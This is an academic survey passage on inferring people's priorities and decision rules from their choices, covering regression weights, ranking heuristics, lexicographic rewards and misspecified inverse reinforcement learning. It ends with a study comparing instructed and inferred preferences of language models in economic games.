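In both experiments on recovering biases, Banerjee and colleagues gave the method the drivers' true rewards, and they left inferring rewards and biases together for later work. An observer watching a human driver would know neither. If the driver clips a traffic cone, she may not have noticed it, or she may have noticed it and not minded hitting it. Her route might be the same in both cases, but a record of where she was looking could help tell them apart.

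## Decision rules and orders of importance without a utility function

The models of doctors and drivers in the last section still assume that the agent chooses well, given what it has noticed. An older approach from psychology doesn't need this assumption. Researchers collect many of a person's judgements, record the facts she had each time, and look for a formula or rule that predicts the judgements from those facts. This can show, for example, how much a patient's age affects a doctor's decisions, without specifying what the doctor wants.

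### Reading weights from judgements

Policy capturing, or judgement analysis, starts with a set of cases described by the same cues, or pieces of information. A doctor might rate 100 patients from 0 to 100 for how urgently they need a scan, given each patient's age, blood oxygen and so on. The analyst then uses linear regression to find the weights that come closest to reproducing her ratings:

rating = constant + b₁ × cue₁ + b₂ × cue₂ + ... + error

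The best weights minimise the sum of the squared errors. Analysts treat them as a measure of how important each cue is to the doctor.

Suppose Dr Jones scores patients by adding 4 points for each percentage point by which their oxygen falls below normal, and half a point for each year of age. We can't compare these weights directly, because they are in different units. The usual solution is to multiply each weight by the cue's standard deviation, which measures how much the cue varies between patients. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points for oxygen and 20 years for age, the results are 8 and 10, so age looks more important. If Jones moves to a ward for the elderly, where oxygen varies as much as before but ages have a standard deviation of only 3 years, the figure for age falls to 1.5. Oxygen now looks more important, although she still uses the same rule. An analyst comparing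 doctors should therefore give them the same cases.

Cues that go together cause another problem. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gives an example in which one cue has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgements and another has none, but the two cues have a correlation of 0.71 with each other. The regression gives them standardised weights of 0.8 and −0.57. The second cue gets a substantial weight even if the judge never saw it. Hoffman proposed using relative weights instead:

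relative weight = standardised weight × correlation with the judgements / R²

Here R² is the share of the variation in the judgements that the formula accounts for. The relative weights add up to 1, and in this example they are 1 for the first cue and 0 for the second.

But the same numbers could come from a judge who does use the second cue. Suppose a doctor rates how ill children are by how fast they breathe, allowing for the fact that younger children naturally breathe faster. If she corrects for age exactly, her ratings won't be correlated with it, and age will get a relative weight of zero. Yet she would rate the children differently if she didn't know their ages.

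### What a good formula leaves open

Hoffman asked two people to judge the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information about each. The formula's predictions correlated 0.95 and 0.83 with their judgements. The judges were not perfectly consistent when they rated the same profiles again some days later. After allowing for this inconsistency, the formula accounted for practically all the variation in the first judge's ratings and about 82% of the variation in the second's.

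Hoffman warned that even a formula that perfectly predicted a judge's answers would not show how the judge thinks. For example, a judge might add two positive numbers, X and Y, or calculate the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. Both calculations always give the same result, so nobody could tell from the answers which one the judge had used. Hoffman called such a formula a "paramorphic representation", borrowing a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula alone doesn't describe the structure. The weights from policy capturing are another kind of "as if" description, although they don't require the judge to be pursuing a goal.

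Judges' own accounts of which cues mattered may not match the relative weights inferred from their ratings. Hoffman had his judges divide 100 points among the cues according to how important they thought each had been. One judge's points agreed closely with the relative weights, but the other's differed noticeably for three of the nine cues. The formula reproduced this second judge's ratings almost perfectly, so a poor fit can't explain the disagreement.

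Hoffman also describes a psychologist who judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. He said he looked for patterns, and that some pairs of scores mattered only when both were extreme. A formula that included these patterns correlated 0.88 with his judgements, but a plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. He had also overestimated how much the patterns affected his judgements. Hoffman suggests that people may like to think they are more complex than they are, but says it would be reckless to generalise from one person. The psychologist may still have been right that he looked for patterns, since a weighted sum can closely match the judgements of someone who does so if the patterns seldom change the answer.

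### Rules that stop at the first decisive cue

A person may rank the cues instead of weighing them. Take-the-best is one such rule for choosing between two options, such as judging which of two German cities has more people. The person checks the most trusted cue first, perhaps whether she has heard of each city. If she has heard of only one, she picks it and checks no other cues. Otherwise she goes on to the next cue, and she guesses if no cue favours either city.

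The matching heuristic applies the same idea to a single case. It has a default decision, such as granting bail, and a ranked list of warning signs. A court using it might first check whether the prosecution had opposed bail, then whether an earlier court had refused it, then whether the police had held the defendant. The first "yes" would end the search and lead to a restrictive decision, which the remaining facts couldn't reverse, however favourable they were. If every answer was "no", the defendant would get bail.

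Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared this heuristic with a weighted model of bail decisions in two London courts. The weighted model represented due process, under which a court should consider all the relevant facts. The heuristic, which relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, predicted bail decisions better in both courts, and Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing the buck". The earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, so the judges were apparently not just using them as a summary of the facts. But the police and prosecutors might have reacted to something Dhami did not record, such as a defendant's manner, and the judges might have reacted to it too.

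The psychologist Arndt Bröder objected that the comparison was unfair, because the heuristic could use the number of cues that worked best while the weighted model had to use all of them. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, let the number of cues vary in both models when they analysed 639 cases from two traffic judges in Israel. They added up each offender's fine, licence suspension and prison term on a common scale and counted the harsher half of the punishments as severe. They fitted each model to a random half of the cases and tested it on the other half, repeating this 50 times.

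Leiser and Schatzberg also found that the heuristic depends on whether its warning signs are chosen by counts or by proportions. Suppose 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women get a severe punishment. Using counts makes "is a man" the warning sign, because more men are punished severely, while using proportions makes it "is a woman", because women are more likely to be. An analyst who wanted to know what a judge held against defendants would therefore get opposite answers from the two methods. Dhami had used counts. When Leiser and Schatzberg used proportions instead, the heuristic's accuracy rose from 57% to 61%.

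The weighted model did significantly better than the heuristic with Dhami's way of counting. There was no significant difference with the improved version, although the heuristic used fewer than two cues on average and the weighted model used between six and nine. Letting the weighted model choose its cues did not make it more accurate here, though Bröder's objection was reasonable. Neither model was very accurate, given that a coin toss would be right half the time, so the tie is weak evidence that the judges used only one or two cues.

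Judge A's decisions also depended on the combination of a defendant's ethnicity and absence from court, which neither plain weights nor a ranking of single cues would reveal. He severely punished 89% of Arab defendants who didn't come to court, compared with 49% of Jewish defendants who didn't come and about 45% of each group who did. A weighted sum of separate cues would spread this difference over all Arab defendants and all absent ones. However, only about 28 defendants were both Arab and absent, and the percentages aren't adjusted for the seriousness of the offences. Leiser and Schatzberg wanted to compare the models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decided.

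### Weights that act like a ranking

Even perfectly consistent choices may not show whether someone weighs cues or ranks them. Suppose Dr Khan has to decide which of two patients to scan first. She knows whether each one has low oxygen, confusion and a fever, and she gives these signs 4 points, 2 points and 1 point. There are eight possible patients:

| Low oxygen (4) | Confusion (2) | Fever (1) | Total |
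|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | No | 0 |

Dr Lowe uses no points. He scans the patient with low oxygen first. If both or neither have it, he scans the confused patient first, and if that doesn't settle it, the one with a fever. He puts the eight patients in the same order as Khan, because she gives low oxygen more points than the other two signs together, and confusion more than fever. The two doctors agree about all 28 pairs of different patients, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of their choices between such patients.

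The size of the weights may therefore mean very little. Weights of 100, 2 and 1 would also produce these choices, so an analyst can conclude only that Khan gives low oxygen more weight than the other two signs combined, not that Khan considers it twice as important as confusion.

Choices can, however, rule out a ranking. If Khan's weights were 4, 3 and 2, she would scan a patient with both confusion and fever before one with only low oxygen, but she would still put low oxygen ahead of either of the other signs alone. No ranking of the three signs could produce all of these choices. The analyst could also measure how severe each sign is, since a doctor who weighs the signs might put a slightly low oxygen level behind a dangerously high fever, while a doctor who always looks at oxygen first would not.

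Mistakes might help too, if the analyst knew how they came about. Suppose Khan is noisily optimal with ρ = 1. She would put a patient with only low oxygen ahead of one with both other signs 73% of the time, because their totals differ by only 1 point. She would put the same patient ahead of one with no signs 98% of the time. Lowe decides both cases by looking at oxygen, so if all his mistakes came from misreading it, he would err equally often in both. But this comparison depends on a theory of the doctors' mistakes, which the analyst can't get from their choices.

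### What the order of search adds

Psychologists developed Mouselab to find out what people look at before they choose. It is a computer display that hides each piece of information about the options until the person clicks on it. Someone choosing between flats might reveal the rent of one, then the rent of another or the size of the first. The program records what she uncovers and in what order.

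In a version for doctors, Lowe would open the boxes showing both patients' oxygen levels and stop if only one was low. If each sign was equally likely to be present or absent, he would open 3.5 of the six boxes on average. A doctor who added up each patient's points before comparing the totals would open all six. She would probably finish one patient before starting the next, while Lowe would go back and forth between them.

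These records are still not conclusive. If Khan saw that only one patient had low oxygen, she would know the other signs couldn't change her decision, so she might stop where Lowe does. A doctor who uses a ranking, meanwhile, may read everything out of curiosity. Covering the information may also change how people decide, since a doctor who can see a whole chart at a glance has less reason to stop early than one who has to open six boxes.

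In *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (2022), Jain, Callaway and colleagues extended Mouselab to planning several steps ahead. In their game, a person moves a spider through a web along one of six paths, each with three stops. Each stop raises or lowers her score by up to $48. The amounts are hidden, but she can reveal any of them for $1 each before she moves. The amounts vary most at the ends of the paths, so it usually makes sense to check the ends first.

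Someone who ends up on a good path may have planned well or been lucky, but her clicks show which places she considered. At first, one participant checked two of the nearest stops and then chose a path. By the last round, she was checking three of the final stops instead.

Jain and colleagues infer the strategy behind such clicks with an inverse model. They started with 79 strategies of 13 types they had identified from people's behaviour in these games. The strategies differ in what a person checks first, such as immediate or final rewards, and in when the person stops checking, for example on finding a path worth at least $48. The method compares how likely each strategy was to produce the observed clicks. If a far-sighted strategy leads to a click on a final stop 90% of the time and a short-sighted one 20% of the time, three clicks on final stops are about 91 times as likely under the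 far-sighted strategy. The full method also allows for people who carry out a strategy imperfectly, switch strategies between rounds or follow none of the 79.

In simulations, where Jain and colleagues knew the true strategies, the method identified them accurately. With human players, it detected that feedback made them change their strategies more, and that they planned differently when the rewards were laid out differently. These results suggest that the method detects real differences in how people plan. They don't show that every person's strategy is on the list, and someone using an unlisted strategy could appear to be using a listed one inconsistently.

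The clicks show which information a player treats as important, but not why. A player who checks only the nearest stops may care too much about immediate rewards, or she may not have realised that rewards vary more at the final stops.

### Ranking aims instead of cues

The rules so far rank pieces of information, but an agent can also rank its aims. A cancer doctor might first make sure that a treatment leaves the patient with enough white blood cells, and only then try to shrink the tumour as much as possible. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, proposed a method for inferring such an order. It uses reward functions but doesn't assume that a single one can represent everything the agent wants. Unlike most inverse reinforcement learning, which learns directly from actions, it learns from comparisons between whole treatment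 histories, such as an expert's statement that one patient's course of treatment was better than another's.

Each aim i has its own reward function rᵢ and a threshold εᵢ, below which differences count as small. For two options A and B, the method calculates

P(A is clearly better on aim i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ]))

when the reward is scaled so that the usual noise parameter equals 1. If A's advantage is exactly εᵢ, this probability is 50%. With two aims, the probability that the agent prefers A is

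P(A clearly better on aim 1) + P(no clear difference on aim 1) × P(A clearly better on aim 2)

The second aim therefore matters only when the first leaves the choice open. The method searches for the reward functions and thresholds that make the observed comparisons most likely. It infers both the aims and their order, whereas earlier methods for inferring rankings needed a list of candidate aims.

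The thresholds let the model describe choices that no single score could explain. Suppose a transplant committee gives priority to the patient who needs a liver most urgently, judged by how long each could survive without one. If those survival times differ by less than 65 days, the committee ignores the difference and compares how much longer a transplant would let each patient live.

| Patient | Extra urgency compared with Chen | Extra life from a transplant |
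|---|---|---|
| Adams | 80 days | 100 days |
| Baker | 40 days | 200 days |
| Chen | 0 days | 300 days |

The committee prefers Chen to Baker and Baker to Adams, because the patients in each pair differ little in urgency and the first would benefit more from a transplant. But it prefers Adams to Chen, because their urgency differs by 80 days, which is too much to ignore. No single reward function can represent these preferences, because it would have to score Chen above Baker, Baker above Adams and Adams above Chen.

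Hüyük and colleagues first simulated cancer doctors who aimed to keep the average white blood cell count above a limit and then minimise the tumour, but who made many random choices. The method inferred ranked rewards from a simulated expert's verdicts on 1,000 pairs of treatment histories. These rewards correctly predicted 92.4% of new verdicts, compared with 89.1% for a single reward function inferred from the same verdicts. Treatment plans based on the ranked rewards were preferable to the doctors' own in 72% of comparisons, compared with 66% for plans based on the single reward and 75% for the best possible plans.

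The ranked model had an advantage here because the simulated expert ranked its aims. When Hüyük and colleagues simulated an expert with a single reward function instead, the ranked model still did best, but by a smaller margin. It can imitate a single reward function, so its success doesn't by itself show that an agent has ranked aims.

They then studied how the United States allocated livers in 2019. They treated each transplant as a preference for the recipient over every other patient on the list who could have had that liver, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons from 3,942 livers. They estimated each patient's need from how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and the benefit from how much longer the patient would live with one. In the single reward function, each day of need counted for as much as 1.6 days of benefit. In the ranked model, the first reward function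 depended almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit.

Hüyük and colleagues conclude that a difference in need of more than 65 days guarantees the liver to the needier patient, however much more the other patient would benefit. Their fitted model doesn't guarantee this. If one patient's need is greater by 100 days but the other would gain 1,000 more days from a transplant, the ranked model gives the needier patient the liver about 60% of the time, or 86% if the difference in need is 200 days. This is still very different from the single reward function, which gives the needier patient less than a 1% chance in the 100-day case.

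The inferred order, need above benefit, agrees with how the system worked. American rules offered livers according to a score of how ill patients were, and clinicians could then decline an offer to wait for a liver that would benefit their patient more. This agreement is a useful check on the method, because the rules existed independently of the data analysis. It also shows that the recovered priorities belong to a system in which officials wrote one rule and many clinicians applied others, so it is possible that no individual clinician ranks need above benefit.

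### Finding every rule that fits

A short list of rules may leave out the one an agent uses, so an analyst may prefer to search through all rules of a general kind. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, do this for two kinds of model. One is shortlisting, in which the agent first removes options that lose to another on one criterion, then chooses from the rest by a second. The other is Masatlioglu and colleagues' model of limited attention.

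Suppose a doctor chooses drug X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, but picks X when all three are available. No single ranking fits these choices. Shortlisting could explain them if she first rules out Z whenever Y is available, perhaps because Y is a cheaper version of the same drug. She then picks the most effective drug left, ranking Z first, X second and Y third.

Akgün and Gerasimou look for such explanations using constraint programming, which rules out large groups of possibilities at once instead of checking each in turn. The doctor chose Z when only X and Z were available, so X can't have removed Z from the shortlist. Similar reasoning from her other choices leaves only two possible removals, in which X removes Y or Y removes Z. If only the first occurred, the shortlist from all three drugs would be X and Z, and she would choose Z instead of X, the drug she actually chose. Any shortlisting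 explanation must therefore have Y removing Z. The program then finds all 12 explanations of this kind. Even with only four options, an exhaustive search would have to check more than 7 million pairs of criteria for shortlisting, and 630 million combinations of rankings and attention patterns.

Limited attention can also explain the doctor's four choices, in 11 different ways. In one of them, she ranks X first, Y second and Z last, and takes Z over X only because she overlooks X when Y isn't available. So Z is her favourite drug under the shortlisting explanation and her least favourite under this one. A hospital that wanted to stock her favourite would need to know which explanation was true.

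Akgün and Gerasimou applied their method to members of a knitting website, mostly older women, who chose dresses or ponchos from menus of different sizes. For 195 of the 277 people who chose dresses and 169 of the 336 who chose ponchos, a single ranking explained all of that person's choices. The table shows how often each model perfectly fitted the remaining people and 10,000 simulated people who chose at random. It also includes a second attention model, in which a person who notices an item on a large menu would also notice it on any smaller menu that includes it.

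| Model | People choosing dresses | Random choices of dresses | People choosing ponchos | Random choices of ponchos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Second attention model | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |

The limited-attention model fitted every knitter's choices of ponchos, but it would have fitted any choices, even random ones, so its perfect score is no evidence that the knitters overlooked anything. One reason is that nobody saw menus of three ponchos, so no data constrained the model's assumptions about attention on those menus. Shortlisting fitted few people, but it hardly ever fitted random choices, so a fit is much better evidence that someone was shortlisting.

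The attention model also allowed many explanations of the choices it fitted, with an average of 1,932 for each person who chose dresses. Akgün and Gerasimou reduced these to about eight by discarding any explanation if another had the same ranking but assumed that the person considered more of the options. This makes the results easier to use, but the choices themselves can't justify preferring explanations closer to full attention.

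A simpler alternative to these models is that people have one ranking and occasionally make mistakes. Changing one of 11 choices made 68% of the inconsistent dress choosers fit a single ranking, and changing one or two of 16 did the same for 80% of the inconsistent poncho choosers. Random choices seldom came that close. Usually only one ranking needed so few changes. An analyst who insists on explaining every choice may therefore learn less about what people like than one who allows for a few mistakes.

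### Rules against weights

Supporters of rules argue that people rarely have the time or ability to weigh many facts, so a short ranked list is a more plausible description of what they do. Critics reply that a flexible enough set of rules can fit almost any behaviour. The poncho results support this criticism, but only for one model. How much behaviour a model excludes matters more than whether it uses rules or weights.

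A weighted model is sometimes more flexible than a ranking. With three warning signs that all count in favour of a scan, and no ties, weights can put the eight patients in 12 different orders, only six of which match a ranking of the signs. A weighted sum can fit any choices by a doctor that a ranking fits, but not the reverse, so the ranking deserves some extra credit when both fit equally well. The ranking loses this advantage if the analyst may also redefine the signs, combine them and decide how many to use, as Leiser and Schatzberg did for the traffic judges. They tested each version on cases they had set aside, which limits the benefit of this freedom.

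Rules also predict what information an agent will look for, which weights alone do not. If Lowe stops at the first decisive sign, he shouldn't pay to see a patient's temperature once he knows that only one patient has low oxygen. If he regularly does, he is either curious or not following the rule, and the analyst can find out which by changing the temperature and seeing whether his choice ever changes. A similar experiment could test Dhami's account of the bail courts, using realistic written cases in which the facts stay the same and the prosecution's request varies.

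A hospital that only wants to forecast how many scans Khan and Lowe will order can use either account without knowing which is right. The difference could matter if the hospital buys a better thermometer. More precise readings might lead Khan to give extra points for a very high fever, and so to scan some patients before others with slightly low oxygen. Lowe would look at the new readings only when oxygen and confusion didn't determine the order.

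## Wrong models of the agent and how to detect them

A misspecified model makes false assumptions about how an agent decides, but it does not always give the wrong priorities. Dr Lowe ranks the signs and does not add anything up. An analyst who describes him with weights of 4, 2 and 1 still learns which sign matters most to him. An analyst who wrongly assumes that Dr Cole knows her test's accuracy does get her priorities wrong, because he underestimates how much she minds a wrong diagnosis.

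No model of a person is exactly right. Analysts still need one, because behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. They therefore need to know which errors are tolerable and how to detect the others.

### Errors that leave the order intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors are affordable. The analyst assumes that a planner f turns the agent's reward function into its policy, but the agent really uses another planner, g. With unlimited data, he learns the agent's policy, g(R), exactly. He then looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under his own planner:

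f(R′) = g(R)

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, use two standards for whether R′ is close enough to the true R. The weaker one requires R′ and R to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies the same way. The weaker standard is enough for a helper who can work out the best policy, but Skalse and Abate point out that nobody can do this in most complex problems. The helper then has to choose among imperfect policies, which requires the whole ranking.

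Two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of these changes turns one into the other:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Giving each state a number Φ, then adding γ × Φ when the agent enters a state and subtracting Φ when it leaves, where γ is the discount factor. The additions and subtractions cancel out over time.
- Moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If positive and negative results are equally likely, a doctor who gains 10 from a positive result and nothing from a negative one values the test as much as a doctor who gains 5 either way.

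The analyst's planner is robust to the agent's real planner if every reward R′ he could infer is equivalent to the true reward R by the chosen standard. Skalse and Abate worked out which real planners each of the three most common models is robust to. One of these models, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Assumed model | When it finds the right optimal policies | When it finds the right order of policies |
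|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the agent is optimal and sometimes takes every optimal action | No guarantee, even if the agent is optimal |
| Noisy optimality | If the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If the agent is noisily optimal, whatever its ρ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If the agent fits the model, whatever the size of its bonus |

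If a doctor always orders the scan, an analyst who assumes she acts optimally can't learn how she ranks her other options. Assuming noisy optimality, meaning that she chooses better options more often, lets him infer a full ranking from how often she chooses each one, but he can identify her favourite correctly and still misrank the others. Suppose a doctor values a scan at 2, a blood test at 1 and stopping without a test at 0. She often forgets that the blood test exists, so she scans 60% of patients, stops for 30% and orders the blood test for 10%. The analyst correctly infers that she likes the scan best, but he also infers that she would rather stop than order a blood test, so he would advise the hospital to send her patients home untested if the scanner broke.

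In the first section, a wrong ρ distorted the estimate of the doctor's priorities because the analyst had fixed the scan's cost at 1. He assumed a ρ of 2 instead of 1, and put the doctor's weight on a missed disease at 15 instead of 20. If he had let the cost vary too, and had seen patients with different risks, he would have found a cost of 0.5 and a weight of 10, which keeps the true ratio of 20 to 1.

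### Small errors with large effects

With any of the three models, an analyst can infer the wrong reward function by using the wrong discount factor or misjudging what the agent's actions lead to. This is a problem because analysts often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In 2022 Skalse and Abate suspected that a slightly wrong discount factor would give a reward function similar to the true one, but they left the question open.

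Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions put all policies in the same order and 1 means that they put them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5. They prove that if the analyst's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the analyst can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

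Suppose the true discount factor is 0.95 but the analyst assumes 0.94. He compares two reward functions that differ only in their rewards for intensive care. The second adds 940 when a patient enters and subtracts 1,000 when the patient leaves one step later. Under the assumed factor, the later loss is worth 0.94 × 1,000 = 940 at the time of entry, so the two changes cancel and both functions fit the doctor's behaviour equally well. Under the true factor, the loss is worth 950, so the second function gives every such stay a net loss of 10 units, as much as the doctor gains from a correct diagnosis.

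A wrong view of the environment causes the same problem. If the analyst thinks half of all tests come back positive, he can't tell whether the doctor gains 1,000 from each positive result and loses 1,000 from each negative one, because the two average out to zero. But if 51% are actually positive, that reward function adds 20 to the expected value of every test.

Few analysts would take rewards of this size seriously, and one who ruled them out in advance would avoid these particular mistakes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions may help, as long as the true one is still among them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a slightly wrong discount factor usually does much harm, but an analyst who wants a guarantee still has to get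 it from what he already knows about the rewards.

Errors can also arise because the record of behaviour is only a sample. Skalse and Abate prove that if a planner's policy changes smoothly with the rewards, as it does under noisy optimality, a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred order. Suppose a scan is worth 0.01 to one doctor and −0.01 to another. With ρ = 1, the first orders it for 50.25% of patients and the second for 49.75%. An analyst could easily confuse them after a few thousand patients, although they rank scanning and stopping in opposite orders. This confusion may do little harm when neither doctor cares much, but a doctor who cares a great deal can order scans at the same rate. If the scan is worth 10 to her and her ρ is 0.001, she chooses almost at random and also orders it for 50.25% of patients.

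Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found a similar worst case, in which small, carefully constructed biases in behaviour lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also found that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so making the model more accurate is worth the effort.

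One of these conditions, strong log-concavity, requires roughly that the fit to the data worsen quickly as the rewards move away from their best values. This condition is easier to meet when the agent's choices are mixed. Under noisy optimality with ρ = 1, an analyst who mistakes a scan rate of 50% for 51% misjudges the scan's value by only 0.04, but one who mistakes 98% for 99% misjudges it by 0.7.

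Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't say whether this condition usually holds and assume that a single reward function fits the data best, when in most real cases several fit equally well. They also object to measuring error by the ordinary numerical distance between reward functions. By that measure, the doctors who value a scan at 0.01 and −0.01 are almost identical, while by Skalse and Abate's they are as different as possible. The numerical distance is more useful to someone who wants to know how much is at stake, but a helper who will act on the inferred rewards needs to rank the options correctly.

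### Four checks

An analyst can learn from theory which errors would be dangerous, but not which ones he has made. Suppose he has concluded from Cole's records that she loses between 10.8 and 31.9 units from a wrong diagnosis, when the true figure is 36. He has four ways to look for his mistake.

The analyst can test parameter recovery by simulating doctors whose priorities he has chosen and running his method on their records, as Jarrett and van der Schaar did. If the simulated doctors assign a loss of 20 to an error and know the test's accuracy, the method should return a range that contains 20. A failure would reveal a programming mistake, too little data, or two parameters that the data can't separate. But success doesn't show that Cole resembles the simulated doctors. The analyst would learn more by simulating doctors who break his assumptions. If he gave some of them a loss of 36 and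 Cole's false belief, his method would return the same range as for Cole, and he would see how badly such a belief could mislead him.

He can also fit the model to some of Cole's patients and predict what she does with the rest. His predictions would be perfect, because Cole and the doctor in his model both stop at a lead of two. Although a wrong prediction would have shown that the model was missing something about her behaviour, perfect predictions show only that it captures her policy for patients of this kind.

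Predicting behaviour in a changed environment is a harder test, but whether it exposes a wrong model depends on what changes. If the hospital added 1.2 to the cost of each test, Cole would still wait for a lead of two. The analyst would then rule out losses below about 27.5, because a doctor with a smaller loss would start diagnosing after one result. The analyst's range would shrink to between 27.5 and 31.9, so he would be more confident and still wrong. Showing Cole the test's true accuracy would expose the analyst's mistake, because that change bears on his false assumption. Skalse and Abate add that even a correct model doesn't guarantee the right optimal policies once the discount factor or the effects of actions change. In their framework, only a change in where the agent starts preserves that guarantee.

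Finally, the analyst can compare the inferred priorities with independently known aims. If the hospital had set Cole's payoffs and she had adopted them, he would see that 36 lies outside his range. This is the only check that tests the inferred priorities directly. It is rarely available, because people seldom need to infer aims they already know. A mismatch can also be ambiguous, since the method may have failed or the agent may never have adopted the aims it was given.

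### Language models in three games

Language models suit this last check because researchers can instruct them to pursue particular aims and observe thousands of their choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026).

Each model played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner, and the instructions stated the partner's rule. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

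- In the public goods game, the number is how many tokens to contribute. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they keep if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource game, the number is how much effort to put into extracting from a shared stock, which regrows but can collapse. The more effort the players make in total, the less each unit of it earns.

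The choices also changed an environmental score, which the game reported separately and never converted into money. Abels and colleagues describe a player's priorities with this utility function:

utility = m × [(1 − a) × own earnings + a × partner's earnings]
  − q × gap between the two players' earnings
  + v × environmental score

The material weight m, the equality weight q and the environmental weight v add up to 1, ignoring the sign of q. A negative q means the player likes inequality. The altruism parameter a is the share of the material weight that goes to the partner. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. If m is 1, the player gains from contributing when −0.4 × (1 − a) + 0.8 × a is positive, that is, when a is above one third.

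Five more parameters describe how the player departs from choosing the best action:

- Precision, which is the ρ of noisy optimality.
- A discount factor for later rounds.
- The probability of looking only one round ahead instead of planning to the end.
- A tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action.
- A lapse rate, which is the probability of choosing completely at random.

The probability of each action is then

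P(action) = (1 − lapse rate) × [(1 − w) × P(action if planning to the end) + w × P(action if looking one round ahead)] + lapse rate / 11

where w is the probability of looking only one round ahead, and the 11 is the number of available actions. Precision and the tendency to repeat affect both of the probabilities inside the square brackets.

Abels and colleagues inferred all of these parameters together, using the same kind of random walk as inverse active sensing. A player who contributes little may care little about its partner, discount the future heavily or fail to plan, and inferring the parameters together shows how these explanations trade off. Their starting assumptions favoured optimal choice, so they attributed behaviour to limited planning or lapses only when the data supported it.

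To give the models known aims, the researchers wrote 24 descriptions of what a player cares about. One gives priority to the environment and treats money and equality as unimportant. Another describes a player who cares about nothing in the game, so it has no target weights. A control condition had no description. For each combination of game, model and description, they used 500 scenarios and played 100 of them ten times each. The models also took ten established and five new tests of social and environmental preferences, such as dividing money with a stranger.

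### Intended and inferred priorities

Without instructions, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own and the other person's earnings in the tests, but their altruism was close to zero in every game. Abels and colleagues then used the priorities inferred from the tests to predict choices in the last round of each game, where players have no future to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference between the tests and the games.

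The environmental weights were also lower in the games, but this comparison is less convincing. In most of the environmental tests, the tokens went to a charity for a stated environmental cause, whereas the games used an abstract score. A model could give the environment the same priority in both settings and still weight a point less than a token for a charity.

With instructions, the inferred priorities broadly followed the intended ones. The table gives averages over the three models, and the games column is also averaged over the three games.

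| Parameter | Intended | Inferred from games | Inferred from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Equality weight | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Equality weight | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Equality weight | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Material weight | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Material weight | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material weight | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material weight | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

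In the games, the inferred values matched the intended ones well at the extremes, but intended material weights of 0.33 and 0.5 gave nearly the same result. The correlation between intended and inferred values was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, but many of the targets were extreme, and telling a selfish player from a generous one is enough to produce a high correlation. A high correlation also doesn't show that the weights are the right size, since a method that halved every weight would have a perfect correlation. Someone who instructs a model to balance money against the environment needs to know the size of the weights, for which the evidence is weaker.

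The intended weights are also only a translation of instructions that contained no numbers. Describing the environment's importance as "particularly strong" doesn't clearly mean a weight of 0.5. If a model given this description behaves as if its weight were 0.7, it may have misread the instruction, or Abels and colleagues may have assigned the wrong number to the description.

The largest discrepancy came from players instructed to care only about the environment. Their intended environmental weight was 1, and the inferred weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the resource game. The players may have followed the instruction less closely in the resource game, but that game can also make selfish and environmental motives hard to separate.

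In one scenario the rules allow, the stock is full at 25 and can regrow by 10 each round, and the partner makes an effort of 4. A player who makes an effort of x earns 10 + 0.2 × x × (8 − x) tokens, which is highest at x = 4. At that effort, the two players together take 8 units from the stock, which regrows completely. An effort of 4 is therefore the best choice for a player who wants only money, and no worse than any other for a player who wants only to protect the stock. An observer could predict this choice correctly every time without learning which kind of player he was watching.

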